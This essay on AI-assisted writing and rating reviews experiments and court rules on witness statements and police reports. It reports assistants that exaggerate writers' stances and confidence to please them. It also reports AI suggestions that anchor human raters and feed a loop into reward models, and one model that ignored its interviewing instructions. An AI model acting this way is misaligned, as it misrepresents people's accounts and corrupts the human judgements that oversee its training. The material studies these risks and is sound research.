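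The AI versions also made different writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities readers rated. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. An investigator reading AI-assisted statements would therefore find it harder to tell a hesitant witness from a certain one. Using different assistants would not solve this problem, because the three models generally shifted readers' impressions in the same direction.

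Readers acted on these impressions. In a game with real money, they entrusted an average of 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to writers who had used AI. The increase was 0.6 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions least and 2.5 pence where it had changed them most. Writers who had used AI seemed more trustworthy, although readers had learned nothing new about their honesty.

Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the AI from exaggerating writers' opinions. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference. When they generated several paragraphs and selected the one predicted to match the writer's stance most closely, the exaggeration fell by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the selected paragraphs also made the writers seem less clear and confident. So a company that trains its assistant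 to please writers has little reason to remove the exaggeration.

### Help for people who find writing hard

A statement written without help can also misrepresent its author. A witness who speaks little English may write that the van "came fast" because she lacks the words for what she saw, and a reader may think she is being vague. If an assistant helps her say what she means, the edited statement conveys her evidence more accurately than her draft did.

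The British writers' choices give this argument some support. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, even though they had already written their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no effort. In just over half of those cases, or about a third of the total, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion by comparing the AI's paragraph with the writer's, not with the writer's actual opinion. If a writer's paragraph understated her opinion, some of the distortion they measured was a correction.

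However, the same people generally disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, and then approved paragraphs that did. They may have been judging polish as much as accuracy. They were also a sample of the British public, not selected for difficulty with writing. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their writing experiment, and all but seven of Zindulka and colleagues' participants were native speakers. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the people for whom the argument is most persuasive.

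Those people may also be the least able to check the result. Someone who doesn't know the difference between "the van slowed" and "the van hesitated" can't tell whether the assistant used the right one. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey of young people's use of AI in which those who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed it tended to add their own thinking. Help with English can also erase something the writer meant to include. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports the effect named in its title.

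The large gain in apparent confidence among unsure writers is consistent with both sides of the argument. When an assistant makes a hesitant witness sound confident, it corrects a false impression if she hesitated because of her English, but hides real doubt if she barely saw the light. The finished statement looks the same either way. Researchers could tell these cases apart by having people describe an event in their first language, getting an independent translation, and checking whether their own English version or the AI-assisted one was closer to the translation.

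## Experiments on raters who see the AI's answer first

Raters often just read a text or a pair of answers and choose a label or a preference, without writing anything. Developers and researchers sometimes show them a model's choice first, expecting that checking a label takes less time than choosing one and that a person who can overrule the model will catch its mistakes.

### Labels on which reasonable people disagree

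Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this arrangement with 410 online workers and about 7,000 labelled quotes. The quotes came from recorded community conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. The researchers took 200 quotes from each collection, and five raters labelled each one. The New York collection had 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and the Boston collection had 41.

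Some raters worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers tried all three formats on the New York quotes, then repeated the first with labels from Llama 3.1, an open model, and again with GPT-4's labels on the Boston quotes.

The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, unaided raters took 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's labels and 91 for those who saw Llama's. Only assisted raters had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. Assisted raters on these quotes were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They did no better on questions that tested basic understanding,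 though these questions were too easy to reveal much improvement.

The labels changed a great deal. For the New York quotes, the table shows the share of a model's labels that a panel of five raters also chose.

| Raters who had to agree | Unaided, compared with GPT-4's labels | After seeing GPT-4's labels | After seeing Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
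| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Majority voting makes the influence on each person look larger than it is. If every suggested label were equally convincing, raising each rater's chance of choosing it from about 45% to 70% would be enough to raise the majority figure from 40% to 84%. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Raters found them about as helpful either way, and the 81–87% range covers all three formats. The highlighted labels produced the most unanimous panels.

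These shifts could change a study's conclusions. Unaided panels found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made data the rarest personal motive. Panels that had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied data for second most common.

The models also scored much better against the assisted labels. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds (1 is perfect). GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against unaided panels, but each averaged 0.79 against panels that had seen its own suggestions. For the label "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, even though its answers were the same.

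Some of this gain may be real. A rater considering 20 labels can overlook one that fits, then sincerely accept it when the AI suggests it. The majority view of unaided raters is also an uncertain standard, since the raters often disagreed with one another. Nobody knows the right label for many of the quotes, so the experiment cannot show whether raters recognized a label they had missed or just copied the suggestion. The raters were also crowd workers, and people who know the communities might resist the suggestions more.

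### Suggestions with planted errors

When researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether the AI's answer reminded a rater of something correct or led them into a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen presented a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

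Raters caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count, although the rules appeared on every screen. The witnesses who used GPT-4 to write about a silent video similarly rejected obvious inventions but not plausible errors. Every rater saw a suggestion, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the missed errors people would have made unaided. Difficulty must explain some of them, since on one table where the figure was correct under a technical rule, only 21% of raters said so.

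Raters who liked AI and automation let more errors through. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. A bonus for the top tenth of raters had no meaningful effect, and neither did starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions. Beck and colleagues also required half of the raters to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These raters made fewer corrections, which the paper presents as a warning about extra effort. But these raters also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%).

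Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people who work alone make more random errors, while people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic ones. Copying the machine's labels inflates agreement between raters, so measures of agreement can miss these systematic errors. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modernizing Ground Truth* against treating high agreement as proof that labels are valid.

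Researchers know less about experts. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts judged flaws in clinical trials with a model's output on the screen. Its developers can count the experts' changes, but they acknowledge that the output may have influenced the answers and that they did not measure this. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people in each group, the narrower spread could be chance.

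Replacing the human rater with another model does not remove the problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that including an earlier label in an AI judge's input blocked 48% of its error corrections.

### How a suggestion enters the reward model

An assistant's influence on raters can build up over several rounds of training. Suppose unaided raters don't care whether an answer has bullet points, but the assistant always recommends the one that has them. As in the earlier calculation of inflated agreement, 30% of raters adopt its recommendation and the rest judge for themselves.

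1. The model writes two equally good answers, one with bullet points and one in paragraphs. The assistant, which runs on the same model, recommends the bullet points.
2. Raters choose the bullet points 65% of the time, because the 30% who follow the assistant join half of the other 70%. The developer records every choice as a human preference.
3. To predict a 65% preference, the reward model gives bullet points a bonus of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points.
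4. The developer trains the model to earn higher scores, and it uses bullet points more often.
5. The developer builds the next assistant from the new model, and the assistant recommends bullet points again.

The penalty that stops a model from drifting too far determines how much it changes in step 4. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, then

new odds of bullet points = old odds × e^(bonus/β),

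where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. A model that used bullet points in half of its answers will use them in 65% after one round. If each round continues from the last model and measures drift from it, the share rises to 78% and then 86%. If each round starts again from the original model, it stays at 65%.

Raters who tire of bullet points will object, but their objections have to outweigh the assistant's influence. If 30% of judgements follow the assistant in favouring bullet points, the bonus for bullet points disappears only when 71% of the independent judgements favour paragraphs. The total share favouring bullet points is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29, or about 50%.

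Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar contrast in experiments without human raters. They gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. Traits could grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the last, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. Training a model on its own text without any preferences rarely strengthened a trait. Among runs that used documents, it did so in 12 of 270.

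These results make runaway growth look avoidable, but people can still end up with a constant trait they never asked for. The experiments also simulated raters who always prefer the newer model, a stronger bias than in the bullet-point example. As the traits grew, the models' sentences became short and repetitive, which real raters might have noticed and marked down.

Something like this loop has already occurred with Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) recounts how researchers trained models on its scores and then used the same tool to evaluate them. Perspective too often mislabels African-American English as toxic, so a model that learned this error could score well because of it. Those researchers at least knew that software had produced the labels. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes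 a less visible loop, in which people adopt a model's biases and their decisions become training data for the next model.

The size of the effect in a real reward model is unknown. Raters in the two labelling experiments classified quotes and checked figures, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers. Neither team trained a reward model on the results.

### Critiques that help raters find faults

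Raters also make systematic errors when they work without AI. If they overlook a bug in a program or a false claim in a summary, the reward model learns not to penalize such mistakes. OpenAI researchers therefore tried showing raters an AI's criticisms of an answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked unaided, and others saw eight criticisms from a model, which had also written some of the summaries. The assisted raters found about 50% more faults. To check that assisted raters were not simply agreeing with the model, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Assisted raters found the flaw 45% of the time and unaided raters 27%. The people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of each group's criticisms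 valid (71% and 73%).

The average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when raters saw its criticisms. So a model that helps to judge its own work doesn't always raise its ratings, at least when its task is to find fault. But the raters edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they took from the model, so much of their written feedback was in the model's words. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparisons, the usual format for training a reward model, but found it harder to work with.

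*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors who worked alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to check answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism thought the same of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem. Some of the second raters who saw criticisms may also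 have been too easily persuaded.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in labels could make the trained model worse. The best test would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unaided ratings, then compare them, but the team considered this too expensive.

### A verdict or only the evidence

The form of the assistance also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several forms on a fact-checking task. The task used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, with careful human ratings as the standard. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual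 unaided raters and 80.6% for the majority of several raters.

The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences, more than either people or the AI alone, even though no rater had seen the AI's output.

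The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance, with about 72 raters in each group. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time on the same 280 sentences. Only one kind of help improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right explains why. When the AI was right, the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, even though the screen repeatedly warned raters that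 the information could be misleading.

Showing raters only the AI's verdict harmed their accuracy less than showing them the verdict with reasons. When the AI was wrong, the verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy, but the verdict with a confidence level did. Raters seem to need some further reason to abandon their own judgement, and a fluent explanation or a confidence percentage can provide one.

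Another way to compare these conditions is Goldman's test, which divides the rate at which a checker accepts true claims by the rate at which she accepts false ones. Unaided raters reached the AI's conclusion in about 71% of cases where it was right and 38% where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. For raters shown the evidence, the rates were about 79% and 36%, a ratio of 2.2. A rater's agreement with the AI was therefore slightly more informative when the rater saw the evidence, but the ratings were still not independent, because the AI had chosen the quotations.

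Across the whole set, individual raters who saw the evidence did better than unaided raters but worse than the AI. They beat both only on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers beat the AI overall only by combining its confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence, which scored 91.3%.

Practice may account for part of that last gain, because the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part in this one. In a later round, individual unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped these more experienced raters, and a display that included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with people's ratings still gave 90.3% accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences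 on which they reported their results, so it might work less well on new ones.

### How the question changes the preference

People's stated preferences also depend on what a developer tells and asks them, even if no AI recommends an answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains points for coins and earns a large reward for reaching its destination. The researchers taught all participants the same scoring rules, then asked them to compare short sections of different routes.

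A rater can sensibly compare the sections in at least two ways, by the points the vehicle earned in each or by how close its decisions came to the best possible play. A detour for coins may score higher on the first measure but lower on the second. A training algorithm has to assume one measure, so it will infer the wrong preferences from raters who use the other.

The researchers tried to move raters towards each measure in three ways:

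- Displaying the relevant number beside each route shifted preferences towards that measure, although nobody told raters to use it. About 40 people took part in each group.
- Teaching people to calculate the measure also worked in both cases, with 10 people per group. When raters then moved to a different game, only the lesson about points earned still had an effect. The researchers suspect that the other lesson was too tiring.
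- Changing the question had a smaller effect, with 9 people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved preferences significantly towards points earned, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with random events, one new question significantly shifted preferences towards a measure the researchers had not targeted. Most of the interventions helped a reward model recover the game's true scoring, but teaching people to count points earned made the model perform worse.

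Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same scoring rules beforehand. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they use private standards, so nobody can check whether an intervention has changed them. The experiment also weakens the idea that unaided ratings show people's pure preferences, because even an ordinary question leads raters to judge by some measure. But an ordinary question does not favour the system under evaluation the way the system's own recommendation might.

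### Corrupted or better informed

A developer can measure whether seeing an AI's output makes ratings more or less accurate by testing raters on a sample of items with known answers. Seeing quotations left DeepMind's raters better informed, but persuasive explanations sometimes led them to a wrong verdict.

No such measurement exists for matters of taste or value. If a rater prefers the warmer of two replies to a grieving user, then switches to the more practical one when an assistant recommends it, she may have either noticed something important or deferred to the assistant.

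The switch alone proves little, because people also change their minds without an assistant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model trained on preferences that people and language models had selected together. It reports that even trained raters often could not say with confidence which answer was better.

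Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express an existing opinion. People answer simply because they were asked, or form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, and this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. When the researchers excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

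Even when a rater has no opinion to corrupt, an assistant can give her one. This may be worse for training than if she had chosen arbitrarily, because arbitrary choices tend to cancel out across raters.

It matters whether the assistant gives the rater something she can check. If it points out that the warmer of two replies gets the dead relative's name wrong, she can check the reply and decide how much the error matters to her. If it says only that the more practical reply is better, she learns which reply the assistant prefers but nothing new about either one. An argument about values falls in between, because she can find it convincing without being able to verify it.

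A developer could have an assistant write the best case for each of two replies, then show each rater one of the cases at random. If raters mostly chose the reply defended in the case they read, their ratings would reflect the assistant's persuasiveness more than the quality of the replies. If most raters chose the same reply regardless of which case they read, the assistant would be less likely to have caused that preference. The developer would still need a group that read neither case to learn what raters prefer without the assistant's influence.

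## Court rules on coaching and on AI-drafted statements

Lawyers had to deal with helpers who could sway a person's account long before raters had AI assistants. A witness usually has to talk with the lawyer who calls her before she testifies, because she needs to learn how a trial works and the lawyer needs to know what she will say. Courts try to allow this conversation without letting it change her evidence. English and American courts set different limits on it, and a few courts have now set separate limits for AI.

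### Familiarisation and coaching in England

In *R v Momodou* (2005), Lord Justice Judge held for the English Court of Appeal that nobody may train or coach a witness in a criminal case. The case arose from a fire and disorder at Yarl's Wood immigration detention centre, some of whose staff had attended witness training before the trial. The court welcomed familiarisation, which means explaining the courtroom's layout, the order of events and each person's role. It said the people who run these sessions should know nothing about the case, keep records, use practice material that does not resemble the case, and stop any witness who starts to discuss her evidence.

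The ban does not assume that anyone is dishonest. Lord Justice Judge reasoned that even a witness trained alone, by someone who knows none of the facts, may sense which parts of her account don't fit or aren't quite what people want from her, and adjust them without meaning to. Training several witnesses together makes this much more likely. The line-up experiments support his concern, since a single compliment changed witnesses' memory of how certain they had been.

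In civil trials, a witness's written statement usually replaces her answers to her own side's questions, so much of what influences her evidence happens during drafting. Practice Direction 32 sets the general rule that the statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. Since 2021, trial statements in the Business and Property Courts have also had to follow Practice Direction 57AC. Its guidance warns lawyers that a memory can change without the person noticing, and tells them to avoid leading questions. The Civil Justice Council explains that a lawyer may take the main responsibility for drafting but should not go beyond the notes or recording of what the witness said. The lawyer must also certify that the statement complies with 57AC.

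The witness herself confirms that nobody has encouraged her to include anything that is not her own account. Someone who took a sentence from a chatbot could sign this without considering whether it applies to software.

### Rehearsal in the United States

American lawyers may do much more than English ones to prepare a witness. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 508 (2023) allows them to rehearse testimony, go through the likely cross-examination and suggest words that make a witness's meaning clearer. They may not encourage false testimony or signal answers to a witness on the stand. In English criminal cases, a lawyer may explain the procedure to a witness but may not rehearse the evidence. The American rules mostly separate honest preparation from helping someone lie, so they offer less protection against contamination, because an honest witness can pick up a wrong detail from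 an honest lawyer.

American courts rely on cross-examination to expose the effects of preparation. In *Geders v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court pointed out that a prosecutor can ask a defendant how far his lawyer coached him. Such questioning works best on a witness who knows she is repeating someone else's words. If she has come to remember a detail that someone suggested to her, she will repeat it sincerely, and rehearsal may have made her more confident. Lawyer-client confidentiality also limits what a cross-examiner can ask.

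Preventing coaching in the middle of testimony can also conflict with a defendant's constitutional right to his lawyer's help. In *Geders*, the Supreme Court ruled that a judge could not stop a defendant from speaking to his lawyer during an overnight break in his testimony. In *Perry v. Leeke* (1989), it allowed a complete ban during a 15-minute break, when the two would almost certainly have talked about the testimony.

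In *Villarreal v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a partial ban on discussions between a defendant and his lawyers. David Villarreal was testifying at his murder trial that he had acted in self-defence when the court adjourned for 24 hours. The judge told his lawyers not to "manage" his testimony during the break, but let them discuss other matters with him, such as sentencing. The jury convicted him, and he received a 60-year sentence. On 25 February 2026, all nine justices agreed that the order had not violated his right to a lawyer.

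Justice Jackson, writing for seven justices, held that the limit depends on what lawyer and client discuss, not on how long the break lasts. A lawyer may rehearse a defendant's testimony before he testifies and go over it with him after he has finished. In between, a judge may forbid discussion of the testimony for its own sake, but not advice on whether to plead guilty, even if that advice considers how the testimony is going. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the majority had decided more than the case required.

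The majority was concerned about feedback, because a witness who hears how her first answers were received can adjust the rest. Jackson quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's warning about testimony adapted "to victory rather than to veracity". Justice Alito added that the rule also covers delivery, so a lawyer could not tell a defendant during an overnight recess to stop scowling at the jury.

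A chatbot could give the same feedback if a witness described her day's testimony and asked how to answer better tomorrow. Nobody has a constitutional right to a chatbot's advice, so a judge could presumably forbid this more freely than conversations with a lawyer. But the ruling doesn't stop a witness from rehearsing with a chatbot for weeks before the trial, as American law lets her do with a lawyer.

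### Rules written for AI

The table shows the main rules on AI-assisted statements and police reports, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Place | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | A witness statement must disclose that generative AI did not generate or rephrase its content | In force since 3 February 2025 |
| Ireland, High Court and Court of Appeal | A witness must declare that generative AI did not generate or rephrase the substance of her evidence | In force since 1 September 2026 |
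| England and Wales, civil courts | A factual witness would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of her statement | Recommended on 29 October 2026 |
| Utah | A police report must disclose AI use, and its author must certify that she has reviewed it | In force since May 2025 |
| California | A police report must disclose AI use, and the agency must keep the first AI draft | In force since 1 January 2026 |

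The New South Wales rule is the oldest of these and, on its face, the strictest. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. It also bans using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for an attachment to a statement. The state's Local Court adopted the same rules in its *Practice Note*, which took effect in January 2026. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) listed the Supreme Court's practice note as under review in March 2026.

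The Supreme Court of New South Wales softened its ban just before it took effect. *Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) allows AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement. This seems sensible for tasks like sorting old emails by date. But a witness might also prepare by discussing the collision with a chatbot for an hour, then write every word of her statement herself. She could truthfully disclose that AI had not generated or rephrased it, even though the conversation might have changed what she remembered.

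Ireland's rules have a similar gap. On 29 July 2026, the High Court issued a practice direction that applies to represented parties and to people who represent themselves. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced it together with one for the Court of Appeal. The declaration, set out in the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings*, uses the same five verbs as the New South Wales ban. The witness also declares that the document reflects her "personal knowledge, recollection and evidence", which might catch a contaminated memory, but only if she knows it is contaminated.

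According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), an Irish witness may still use AI for formatting or spell-checking. If she breaks the rules, the court can disregard the document, order costs against a party or strike out a claim. The New South Wales practice note excludes technology that merely corrects spelling or grammar from its definition of generative AI, but it names ChatGPT and Claude as examples, so it isn't clear whether the exclusion covers a witness who asks ChatGPT to correct her grammar. The essay-editing experiments showed that such a request can change the meaning of a text, so a witness in either place should compare the edited statement with her original before she signs.

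Both courts are also wary of using AI to check AI. New South Wales forbids lawyers to use generative AI to verify the citations in their written arguments, and McCann FitzGerald explains that in Ireland a second AI tool is not enough to confirm that a court document is accurate. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a good reason for both rules, though nothing in the texts suggests that they were written with this in mind.

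### The Civil Justice Council's change of wording

The Civil Justice Council borrowed much of the New South Wales wording for its February 2026 proposal, which called for a declaration from the lawyer. In the consultation that followed, it heard concerns that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", Local Government Lawyer reports in *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

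The final report, published on 29 October, broadens the declaration and has the witness make it instead of the lawyer. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), a factual witness would declare that she had not prepared her statement with an AI tool that "generated or influenced its substantive content". The council's working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the use itself or the tool. So the declaration would not rule out any particular tool, as Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

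The word "influenced" covers a case the other two rules miss, at least in theory, because the witness who talked through the collision and then wrote alone could not sign if the conversation had changed her account.

The Civil Justice Council made 15 recommendations and rejected several broader ideas. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* explains that lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments or name the tools they had used, and parties would not need the court's permission to use AI. The Council did not settle what to do about people without lawyers, who may rely on AI most, but it called for urgent work on guidance for them.

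These are only recommendations, and they would take effect only once the committee that writes the civil courts' rules produced a new practice direction. Until then, the older requirement that witnesses use their own words applies. The Civil Justice Council's February report quotes the White Book, the standard commentary on civil procedure, as saying that this requirement generally rules out using generative AI to draft witness statements. So a judge who disapproves of an AI-drafted statement already has grounds to criticise it, as the judge in *Godwin v Godwin* did.

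### Expert witnesses

The rules let expert witnesses use AI more freely but require them to disclose more. In New South Wales, an expert needs the court's permission to draft any part of a report with generative AI. She must then identify those parts and the version of the program, and normally attach a record of how she used it, including her prompts. In Ireland, an expert must disclose the nature and extent of any AI use. The Civil Justice Council's final report recommends that experts declare their AI use in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

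The council's February report cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had already used AI in this work. Courts are acting before the rules change. In November 2026, a UK judge told expert witnesses to be open about using AI, as So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*.

The ban is stricter for factual witnesses because nobody can repeat their observations, but that doesn't justify asking them for fewer records. The New South Wales court asks for an expert's prompts but does not ask a factual witness to keep hers, probably because a witness who has obeyed the ban has none to keep. If she broke it, or used AI for preparation, the prompts would be the best evidence of what happened.

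### Police reports written with AI

California and Utah both allow police officers to use AI to draft the substance of their reports. Utah's Senate Bill 180 (2025) requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A report written wholly or partly with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that she has read it and checked its accuracy.

California's Senate Bill 524 (2025) requires better records of AI-drafted police reports. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Drafts do not count as the officer's statement, but the agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also record who used the program and which video or audio it used.

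A defence lawyer in California can therefore compare the first draft with the signed report, and check both against the footage if she obtains it. In Utah, the certificate may be all she has. The certificate is weak evidence on its own, because an officer who skims a fluent draft can sign it as easily as one who checks every line. The saved draft is also limited as evidence, because few changes could mean either that the draft was accurate or that the officer missed its errors.

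Neither law requires the officer to write down what she remembers before she reads the draft. California's records can show what the AI contributed, but not what the officer would have reported without it. This matters most for things the camera missed, such as the smell of alcohol or a threat made before the recording began.

### How far an assistant resembles a coach

The rules on coaching assume a human coach, who may have a stake in the case, usually has professional duties, and can answer questions about what she did. An assistant has no stake or professional duties and cannot answer such questions. It may still slant a statement as an interested coach would, because it generally pursues whatever goal the user gives it. When the police officer asked Copilot for a tear-jerking victim statement, Copilot supplied the rhetoric. Even without such an instruction, an assistant that tries to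 please its user may strengthen her account, since people in the writing experiments tended to prefer AI versions that made them seem more confident.

The English barristers' professional code forbids rehearsing, practising with or coaching witnesses on their evidence, and a barrister who breaks it risks her career. A developer can instruct an AI assistant not to lead witnesses, but can't rely on the instruction working and won't face a disciplinary hearing if it fails. In the experiment with children, ChatGPT asked mostly closed questions despite its instructions, though current models may do better.

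Courts can question a friend or a police officer about what they suggested to a witness. An AI assistant could only generate a new answer, which might differ from what it told the witness. But courts often can't question lawyers either. In *Villarreal*, Alito noted that a judge could not sit in on a defendant's conversation with his lawyer or ask them about it later, and would have to trust the lawyer's good faith.

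A chat log may be better evidence than any of these people could give, because it can show each question and suggestion in order. The Supreme Court of Ireland warns in its guidance that people may have to disclose what they type into an AI tool. McCann FitzGerald adds that people who enter information in a tool that isn't private may lose legal privilege, the protection that normally keeps conversations with a lawyer secret. A cross-examiner could then learn more about a witness's conversation with a chatbot than about their meeting with a solicitor.

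Logs can disappear, however, and a witness may have used several assistants or deleted an awkward conversation. Even a complete log shows her uninfluenced account only if she typed it before the assistant offered anything. The Civil Justice Council raised a similar problem in February, warning that statements prepared with AI could mislead if nobody had to keep the notes or recordings of a witness's interview. Keeping the log would take a witness little effort, and it seems odd that the rules don't require it when they otherwise depend on her word.

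*Momodou* also treats joint training as especially dangerous, because witnesses learn what others are saying. A shared assistant can also make strangers' accounts more alike, and this is harder to discover than a training session because the witnesses never met and there is no attendance list.

A chatbot that explains who sits where in court, and has no information about the case, does roughly what the English ruling in *Momodou* allows, and it can keep the records that the court wanted. It risks coaching the witness once she types in her own account and asks how it sounds.

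### Objections to the AI rules

Lawyers redraft statements too, so a ban on software can seem arbitrary. Dolan and Hill note that English lawyers may properly help draft a statement, and may even suggest further matters to cover if it omits a relevant fact. Police officers often write a statement from a phone call and read it back to the witness. In Dolan and Hill's view, what matters is that the statement accurately reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and that she has adopted it as true.

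Unlike an AI assistant, a lawyer who follows Practice Direction 57AC works from a record and is accountable for the result. But courts have also had trouble with lawyers' drafting. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), Mr Justice Briggs struck out parts of a witness statement because they contained argument rather than evidence. None of the experiments described so far compared lawyers' redrafts with an assistant's, so it is possible that lawyers distort statements more. If they do, that would be a reason to tighten the rules for lawyers rather than relax them for AI.

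Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers find the word "influencing" in the Civil Justice Council's new wording unclear and fear that it could cover routine preparation and research. For instance, if a witness reads an AI summary of old emails before describing a meeting, the summary may remind her of something true, and she could not easily decide whether it had influenced the substance of her evidence. A narrower word such as "generated" is easier to apply, but it does not cover the changes in memory that the experiments found.

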